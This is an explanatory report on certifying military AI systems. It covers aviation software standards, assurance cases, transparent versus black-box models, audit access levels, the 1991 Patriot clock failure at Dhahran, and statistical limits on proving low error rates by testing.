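# Transparent and black-box AI in defence: what audits, formal proof and bias tests can establish when military systems are certified

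## What certifying a military system requires

Certification is an authority's formal decision that the evidence about a system is sufficient for a stated use. Armed forces have long made such decisions about aircraft, weapons and the software inside them. They now have to make them about artificial intelligence (AI) programs that identify objects in drone footage, combine sensor reports or suggest courses of action to a commander. Many of the most capable programs are black boxes. An observer can record their inputs and outputs but cannot follow the rule that connects them, either because the supplier withholds it or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. In a transparent system, a qualified person can read the rule and trace it from input to output. Most of the difficulty in certifying military AI arises because engineers developed the established certification methods for transparent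 systems.

### Verification, validation and approval

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that the system, and the requirements themselves, suit the intended use. A system can pass verification and still cause fatal accidents. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. The flaw was in the specification, so checking the code against it could not have exposed the problem.

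Military aircraft go through a separate certification for airworthiness. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2013) defines airworthiness as the ability of an aircraft in a particular configuration "to safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved limits. The policy covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Engineers assess the aircraft against set criteria, which for US forces are in the Department of Defense handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). An airworthiness authority then issues the approval, and an authorised official accepts any remaining risk. The organisation that runs the process must be independent enough of the acquisition programme to assess the aircraft objectively. The approval covers one configuration, so anyone who changes the aircraft must check whether the approval still applies.

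Airworthiness certification does not cover whether an aircraft does anything useful or lawful in flight. A drone may be airworthy even if its software mistakes every bus for a tank. Approval to field a weapon, or a system that helps to aim one, is a wider judgement, and in the United States Directive 3000.09 adds rules for autonomous weapons. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the work into testing, which produces data under stated conditions; evaluation, which assesses the data against stated criteria; and the determination to field, which weighs that assessment alongside operational need, cost and schedule. The authority that makes the determination is usually outside the test organisation, and may knowingly accept a faulty system because going without one seems worse.

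### The assurance case

Test results cannot support any of these decisions without an argument. An assurance case is a structured set of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US civil aviation regulator, adds context and assumptions. Context fixes the meaning of terms and the conditions under which a claim applies. Assumptions are statements the case relies on without arguing for them. In one example, a case concludes that engineers have eliminated every identified hazard, on the assumption that they identified every credible one.

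The loss of a British military aircraft shows how much can depend on that assumption. On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Helmand in Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2013), who had led the official review of the accident, recounted in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case (an assurance case about safety), which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. According to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books, those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

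It was true that the Nimrod fleet had flown for three decades, but nobody had explained why this meant a leak could not start a fire. A design can have a long record even if a single leak in the wrong place could cause a disaster. According to the Haddon-Cave Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a competent safety case would have identified the dormant fire risks and prevented the loss. Richard and colleagues worry about the same failure in newer AI systems, where a programme can have a full set of claims and results and satisfy every process requirement, yet still have no good reason to expect the fielded system to behave like the tested one.

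### How conventional software is certified

Civil aviation has the most settled method, and military authorities borrow from it. US forces may build on a certificate from the civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), if the intended military use resembles the civil one and they assess the gaps between the two. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which a committee of industry and regulators finished in 2011. The first version dates from 1982. The standard sorts software into levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from level A, which has the most rigorous objectives, to level E, which has none.

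For example, an aircraft might be required to sound a warning if it descends below 1,000 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this into smaller requirements (read the altitude, read the wheel position, compare, sound the horn), write code for each, and record which lines serve which requirement. Reviewers check the code against the requirement. Testers run cases based on it, say at 1,010 and 990 feet with the wheels up and then down, and measure how much of the code those cases exercised. This measure is called structural coverage. If no test reaches a line, either a test is missing or the line does something that nobody asked for.

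Holloway and Graydon rewrote DO-178C as an explicit assurance case and found it difficult to discern its warrants, the reasons why meeting an objective supports the conclusion. They also observed that the standard depends heavily on system requirements and on a separate safety process. So even the model standard leaves part of its argument unstated, and its reputation rests largely on experience. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that no recorded commercial crash was caused by a failure of software certified under DO-178. That is true only if the 737 MAX crashes are counted as failures of requirements rather than of software.

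Besides the software standard there is a scale of tolerable failure for whole aircraft systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) ties the permitted probability of a failure condition to its severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | order of 10⁻³ or less |
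| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure comes from the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all severe accidents caused by systems. Checking the sum of every hazard proved impractical, so the regulator assumed there were at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a hundredth of the ceiling, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

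No test programme can observe a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a hidden fault has disabled the backup, and the main component fails once in a million hours. If the two failures are independent, the combined failure rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA treats such figures as a supplement to engineering judgement, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. With narrow exceptions, it also rejects any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is.

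This arithmetic suits parts that wear out, but software faults are mistakes in requirements, design or code that are there from the first day. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, so for these mistakes it relies on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. DO-178C is the accepted way of doing that work. Levy and Perl take the 10⁻⁹ target as proof that regulators could set measurable thresholds for AI too. Perhaps they could, but the precedent is weaker than it looks, because aviation certified software by making people account for every line, never by measuring that it fails once in a billion hours.

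### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement of nodes in layers, with links from each layer to the next. An image enters as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Each node multiplies its inputs (x₁, x₂, …) by weights (w₁, w₂, …), adds a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The last layer gives the answer, such as a score between 0 and 1 for "military vehicle".

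At the start the weights are arbitrary, and so are the answers. Developers then feed in examples that people have labelled with the correct answer. A loss function turns each mistake into a number. If a picture of a tank scores 0.3 for "military", one common loss function gives −ln 0.3, or about 1.2; a score of 0.9 would give about 0.1. For every weight, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η a small step size. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection of examples, for what may be millions of weights. Developers tune the design on a separate batch of labelled examples called the validation set, a name that has little to do with validation in the certifier's sense. They keep back a test set to measure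 the result. In the systems that aviation regulators have so far been willing to consider, developers then freeze the weights.

The developers convey what a tank looks like through the examples they choose, without ever writing it down. Training spreads the effect of those examples across all the weights at once. No single weight has to represent gun barrels or tracks, and changing one weight can alter the answers to many unrelated pictures.

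Neural networks undermine almost every step of the conventional certification routine. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot interpret the weights, so they cannot link a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it. Code review reveals little, because the code consists of multiplication and addition. Test coverage also loses its meaning, because every input exercises every node to some degree, so one test case can yield 100 per cent. Agogino and colleagues agree that traceability is a problem for perception tasks in particular, and add that the usual measures of a network's performance do not readily relate to safety objectives.

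The old process still applies to the program that carries out the multiplications on board, which engineers can certify as ordinary software. This certification shows that the computer runs the network faithfully, but not that the network's answers are right. For that, the network must perform as required on inputs that did not occur during development. Agogino and colleagues call this capacity generalizability and hold that developers can establish it only empirically, because nobody can sample every possible input.

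Civil regulators have responded by starting with functions that matter little to safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, for which the FAA agreed a method of compliance at level D, the lowest level that carries any objectives. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not at first accept machine learning at levels A or B. The first edition of an international standard, ED-324, also stops at level C. EUROCAE, one of the two bodies drafting it, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The FAA has objected that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on how the finished network behaves.

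### An example: the drone classifier

Suppose an army wants to put a neural network on a small, unarmed reconnaissance drone that photographs vehicles on the ground. The network labels each vehicle as military or civilian, with a score. An analyst at a ground station receives the picture and the label.

An airworthiness authority could approve this drone without examining the classifier, because a wrong label does not affect how the drone flies. The FAA's scale rates effects on an aircraft and the people in or near it, and a wrong label would rank as having no safety effect. But if the classifier labels a civilian bus as military and someone orders a strike based on that label, the passengers may die. The opposite error, a military vehicle labelled civilian, may leave soldiers exposed. The army can move the score at which the label changes to make one error less common and the other more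 common, but that adjustment cannot eliminate both.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed questions for an authority to ask anyone who proposes an AI system. The list below roughly follows EASA's, adapted to the drone, with some added questions that only a military user would need.

- What may the label influence? Prompting an analyst to look again is one use, and adding a vehicle to a target list is another. What must nobody use it for?
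- What counts as military? The developers need an answer for an army ambulance, a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back, and a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed.
- Over what ground, at what heights, in what weather and with which camera do the developers offer evidence? This stated range is the operating envelope.
- How often may the network make each of the two errors, and who decided that those rates were tolerable?
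- Where did the training pictures come from, who labelled them, and how did the labellers know? Did the developers keep the test pictures apart from the training pictures?
- What happens with dust, camouflage, decoys, or an enemy who has studied the system?
- Do the error rates differ between regions or types of vehicle?
- Does the analyst have the time, the training and the information to overrule a wrong label?
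- How will the unit notice that performance has fallen, and does the approval lapse when the supplier retrains the network?
- What may the certifier inspect? A supplier might hand over the weights, the training pictures and the records of past flights, or it might offer nothing but the labels that come out.

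## What makes an AI system transparent or a black box

In a transparent system, people can understand the rule as well as see it, so the drone classifier would still be a black box even if its supplier handed over all the weights, code and training pictures. With enough patience, a certifier could recompute any label by hand, but still could not state the rule that separates an army lorry from a civilian one.

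Many systems fall between transparent and black-box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes a spectrum. Models in which a reader can see how all the variables act together are at one end. Models with a single guarantee about their form, for example that the model's score never falls when a certain input rises, are further along.

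### From fixed rules to language models

The Patriot air-defence system that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War belongs near the transparent end, because programmers wrote its rules and an engineer with the code can follow each step. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the computer used an object's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where the object would appear next, then searched only that part of the sky.

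A decision tree is a series of branching questions. One for sorting radar tracks might ask whether the object flies faster than 300 knots, then whether it answers a civil identification signal, then whether it is inside an airline corridor. A training program picks the questions and cut-off values from data, but a small tree, unlike a large one, still reads like a checklist that an officer wrote. Rudin notes that older algorithms might use 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. Developers also give up readability on purpose when they add together the outputs of many trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that such methods greatly improve performance but make the model harder to interpret.

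A neural network for recognising targets is near the opaque end, since nobody can work out its rule from the weights. Language models, which developers train to continue a text, are even more opaque. The large ones have billions of weights, and many suppliers let customers only send text and receive text back. A user can ask such a model for its reasons, but the reply is also generated text and may not match the calculation behind the first answer.

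### Secrecy, missing expertise and complexity

A supplier can hide a rule that would otherwise be readable. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret the model if its owner released it, but the owner treats it as a trade secret.

In defence, the state also keeps systems secret. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, where a military's own operators know how a system works, from external transparency, where allies or outsiders know too. Marijan expects military AI to remain highly classified, partly because details could show an enemy how to corrupt the data or interfere with the system. Rudin doubts this kind of argument in civilian life, because people who try to raise a well-designed credit score should become better borrowers.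 Her reply does not apply to war, because a tank crew that learns which features a classifier responds to will cover them with a net.

Sometimes the information is available but the buyer cannot use it. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, give an example from their field, military data science in the Netherlands. Some planning tools learn a user's preferences with a statistical method that assumes smoothness, meaning that a small change in the inputs produces a small change in the result. This assumption may not hold in combat, where conditions can change abruptly, but an officer who has never heard of it will not ask whether it does.

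A contract can require a supplier to disclose how its system works, and training or recruitment can supply missing expertise. Neither helps if the model's decision rule is too complex for anyone to follow. In that case, the certifier must demand a simpler model or rely on indirect evidence.

### What each level of access allows

The amount of indirect evidence an examiner can gather depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels below. The last row is a separate kind of access, which a supplier can grant with or without the others.

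| Access | What the examiner gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the examiner chooses | Test sets; hand-made attacks; automated searches that use only the outputs; attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an answer | All of the above, plus searches guided by those values |
| White-box | Weights, internal signals and the ability to retrain | All of the above, plus attacks calculated from the weights, study of internal mechanisms, and retraining to bring out hidden capabilities |
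| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test findings | Review of data and methods; tests aimed at suspected weaknesses |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and works for any type of model. Casper and colleagues stress that it can rule out little. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the result depends on which ones the examiner thought of. A supplier who knows the test can also fix the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. An examiner who has not seen the training data cannot tell whether it included the test pictures, which would inflate the score.

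With the drone's weights, an examiner could find misleading pictures much faster than by guesswork. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss. The examiner would instead hold the weights fixed and calculate which small changes to the pixels increase the loss most. But the examiner would need the training pictures, not just the weights, to discover that the supplier had photographed every civilian lorry in summer.

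Despite its name, white-box access does not make a neural network transparent, because the network is still complex even when nothing about it is secret. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement for suppliers who fear theft, in which the examiner may run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights.

### Four terms in defence documents

Defence documents call for transparency, interpretability, explainability and traceability, often without distinguishing between them. Marijan finds that some governments use "transparency" to mean disclosing how their systems work and how they test them, while others mean that their own commanders understand a system well enough to step in when it goes wrong. In the technical literature she reviews, interpretability means that the people operating a model understand how it works and why it reached a decision, and explainability means a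 clear technical account of how the model reaches its outputs, without listing every calculation.

Rudin makes a different distinction, which matters more to a certifier. She calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow it, which makes the model its own explanation. An "explainable" black box comes with a second model that approximates the first, and this post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. A requirement for "explainable AI" may therefore admit the black boxes that its drafters hoped to exclude.

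Traceability, which both the US Department of Defense and NATO include in their AI principles, is the ability to connect an output to what went into it. For the drone, a good record would show the picture, camera and software version that produced the label "military", the label's score, and the analyst who accepted it. Even with that record, the army could still not know why the network gave the bus a score of 0.91.

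### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, which is the usual objection to her proposal. Her example is a chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose but had no data behind it and no units on its axes.

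Her best-known example is a rival to COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm found them by minimising

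(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ sets the penalty for complexity. With λ = 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it removes errors on at least 1 per cent of the training cases. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, though for this dataset it took under a minute.

She also gives a reason to expect such models elsewhere. For any finite data set, many different models may come within a small margin of the best achievable accuracy. If this group, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a conjecture about typical data.

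Being able to interpret a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

She derives two possible mandates from this. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She allows that some fields might need a complete black box, but says that she has not met one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, a list that does not include target recognition.

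### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin's claim is strongest for data in rows and columns with meaningful headings, such as maintenance records or radar tracks that list speed, height and heading. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared how well ten models identified people who had had a heart attack from 442,067 health-survey records. The readable model was additive, meaning that it gives each factor, and some pairs of factors, a curve or grid that anyone can plot, and sums the values. It scored 0.8430 and the best black box scored 0.8440, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a random person who had a heart attack above a random person who had not. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model, because removing two pieces of information that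 follow from a heart diagnosis lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the spread between the best and worst models.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, likewise found no strict trade-off on tabular data. But there are exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) compares black-box and readable models on seven datasets. On one of them, boosted trees scored 0.942, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A single decision tree scored 0.844, a new readable network 0.878, and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, only 0.476. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* points out that additive models in particular lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many factors.

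Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are large networks that developers train in advance and then apply to a new table without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the strongest version of one such model beat every model outside its family by more than 200 Elo points on a benchmark of 51 datasets. In the usual Elo formula, from chess, a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. A buyer cannot tell from that lead whether the model won by a wide margin or by a thousandth.

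There is therefore no general trade-off on tabular data, but a particular dataset may have one, and the only way to find out is to try. This favours Rudin's weaker mandate, though meeting it takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for sorting cases into two classes, so a programme office would have to try several. The methods that do the most to keep a model small also took significantly longer to train.

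### Accuracy on images

A pixel has no meaning of its own, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. For images, Rudin proposes a prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures stored as typical and adds up the similarities. A user might see that the network chose "clay-colored sparrow" because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

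In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) replaced the last stage of three existing networks with prototypes and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Accuracy fell by a small amount on each network, from 80.85 to 77.86 per cent on the first, from 84.14 to 82.87 on the second, and from 80.70 to 80.13 on the third. If a drone classifier lost accuracy in the same way, some of the extra errors could be misidentified buses.

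The user also gets less than a readable rule, because the original network still determines what counts as similar, and nobody can read that part. The explanations can also be long. When Janusz and colleagues allowed only ten prototypes per class in a test on 200 bird species, accuracy fell from 87.76 to 67.21 per cent, though further training brought it back to 86.07. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) adds that some methods may select prototypes that do not represent their class. Networks that instead use named attributes, such as wing colour, miss any feature that people have no words for.

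Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, made a similar change to tabular foundation models, so that each prediction became a visible weighted average of training examples. Performance stayed about the same, but again only the last step became readable. For images, then, a certifier can currently have a partly readable model if they accept somewhat lower accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many faults people would catch by reading the model, which none of these comparisons measured.

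### The case for validating opaque systems

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, start from the same distrust of post-hoc explanations as Rudin and go the other way. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice, they argue, and making a complex model explainable may cost accuracy, time and money. Regulators should therefore put more weight on validation, by which they mean showing that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, both before and after deployment. They sort systems into four groups:

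| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid-explainable: reliable and readable, often a simple model such as linear regression for stock control | Valid-opaque: reliable but unreadable, as many deep-learning systems are; needs rules on accountability and liability |
| Not valid | Pre-valid explainable: readable but still unproven; suitable for supervised trials, not for high-stakes use | Non-valid opaque: unreliable and unreadable; needs audits and stress tests before use, and sometimes a ban |

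They warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and they would still require developers to invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefit is significant.

A certifier can see fairly quickly whether a model is readable, but has to infer whether it is valid, which is harder when the model is opaque. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel offer no measurements and leave the methods of validation to future research. Their premise that readable models perform worse is also weak for tabular data, where a readable model often does as well as an opaque one. The premise is stronger for images, so an army that wants the most accurate target recogniser will probably have to argue for a valid but opaque model.

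### The military case for opening the box

Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that neither secrecy nor haste justifies buying a system the buyer cannot examine. They write that companies able to build advanced systems either do not make them explainable or keep the methods secret for fear of losing an advantage. They propose contracts that keep a product closed to the market but allow trusted government partners to audit it. Armed forces would also need enough in-house expertise to use this access.

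A contract that requires disclosure could be enough to make a model that works on tables transparent. A short decision tree, for example, becomes transparent once the supplier discloses it. For a target recogniser, the same contract would give the army white-box and outside-the-box access, and so better tests, but no rule that anyone could follow. Lindelauf and Meerveld concede that explanations of object-detection models often get worse as conditions move away from the training data. A commander would most want an explanation in those conditions.

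### A readable system that failed: Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported 97 wounded. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the area never engaged the missile. The battery's software contained no machine learning, and any engineer with access could have read it.

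GAO traced the failure to the clock. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds when it needed to predict a missile's position. Its registers held only 24 binary digits, and one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time fell slightly short. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth counted, or about 0.0034 seconds per hour. The range gate, the patch of sky that the radar searched, shifted by the accumulated error multiplied by the Scud's speed.

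| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target was outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and ran for days, against missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft. US commanders had declined to attach data recorders, which they feared might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February their data showed the Army's Patriot office that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 per cent, the point at which the system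 lost its target, after 20 hours. Officials did not calculate this before the attack, because they assumed that nobody else ran a battery for so long. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991) show that the tape carrying it had been in Saudi Arabia since 24 February.

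In Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's table, the Patriot would count as valid and explainable for its first hours of running. After 20 hours it was no longer valid, though its code was as readable as before. The readable code did help GAO's staff afterwards. They went through the programs and individual machine instructions, confirmed the cause, and checked the Army's correction by repeating the calculation. When a neural network mislabels a bus, there is no comparable line of code to find and correct.

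## What testing a black-box model can show statistically

Even when nobody can read a model's rule, a certifier can run the model on many cases and count its mistakes. For the drone classifier, testers would collect vehicle pictures not used in training, compare the network's label for each picture with the correct one, and estimate how often the network will be wrong in use.

### The bound from a test without failures

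Suppose the classifier has an unknown probability p of labelling a civilian vehicle as military, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of one correct label is 1 − p, so the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

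Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a classifier labels 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake, the army can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is at most one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower. The 95 per cent means that a classifier with an error rate above one in 1,000 would pass this test less than one time in 20.

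A trial is evidence about an error only if it could have revealed that error. The 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles don't measure how often the network misses tanks, so the army needs a further 3,000 pictures, all of tanks. If only 100 of the civilian vehicles were buses, the upper limit on the error rate for buses alone is three in 100.

After one failure in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The calculation now has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none:

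(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

One mistake in 3,000 trials therefore supports a claim of about one in 630.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to claim one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 7,800 |

Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad classifier extra chances to pass.

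### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

To show that a system meets the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take some 340 years to log those hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argued that testing could not practically confirm very low failure rates. It considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear on average with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first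 fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to show up.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in service but run quickly in a laboratory. They set it aside because flight-control software does not fit that description. Image classifiers partly fit it, since a computer that classifies 1,000 stored pictures a second would get through 3 billion in about 35 days. But it would be difficult to find 3 billion different pictures with known answers. At five seconds a picture, labelling them would take one person about 2,000 working years.

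Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no earlier view of its failure rate should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. They also showed how slowly debugging improves reliability. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because frequent faults show up early and each later fix removes a rarer one.

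These arguments still hold. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Testing can support more moderate claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support that rate. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, writes that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Where it is possible, he argues, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.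 An army might reasonably accept one error in 1,000 from a classifier whose labels only prompt an analyst to look again, and testing can support a claim of that error rate if the test's assumptions hold.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps how an earlier version performed or how carefully the developers worked. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results. The assessor first assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates (the prior), then shifts probability towards the rates that make the observed results more likely. A short test changes these probabilities very little. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe the claim before testing begins.

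It is also hard to justify a complete prior, because it assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. As Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. This goal is normally stricter than the limit b that the customer requires. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

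θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident before testing that the drone classifier's error rate is at most one in 10,000, and the army wants 95 per cent confidence that it is at most one in 1,000. About 830 trials without an error are enough. If the assessor starts at 50 per cent, the number rises to about 3,270. The difference comes entirely from the assessor's prior confidence, so a certifier should examine the grounds for it as closely as the test itself. If the error rate the assessor starts out confident in is no lower than the one the army requires, error-free trials do not raise the worst-case confidence.

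A failure can lower confidence far more than it does in the simple bound. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor in a self-driving car that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. Suppose the assessor assumes a minimum overall failure rate but allows that one type of error, such as needless intervention, might never happen. In the least favourable prior, all the probability given to a good monitor then goes to one that never intervenes needlessly. A single needless intervention rules that monitor out, and worst-case confidence falls to zero, however long the system then runs without failure. If the log records only "failure", without the type, the same calculation gives a more flattering result, with confidence above zero. To prevent confidence from falling to zero, the assessor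 needs evidence for a minimum rate of each error separately. For the drone, the army should at least record whether each mistake was a bus labelled military or a tank labelled civilian.

### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, the test cases resemble real use, every case has a correct label, the system stays the same, and nobody has tuned the system on the test set. A military test can easily violate all five conditions.

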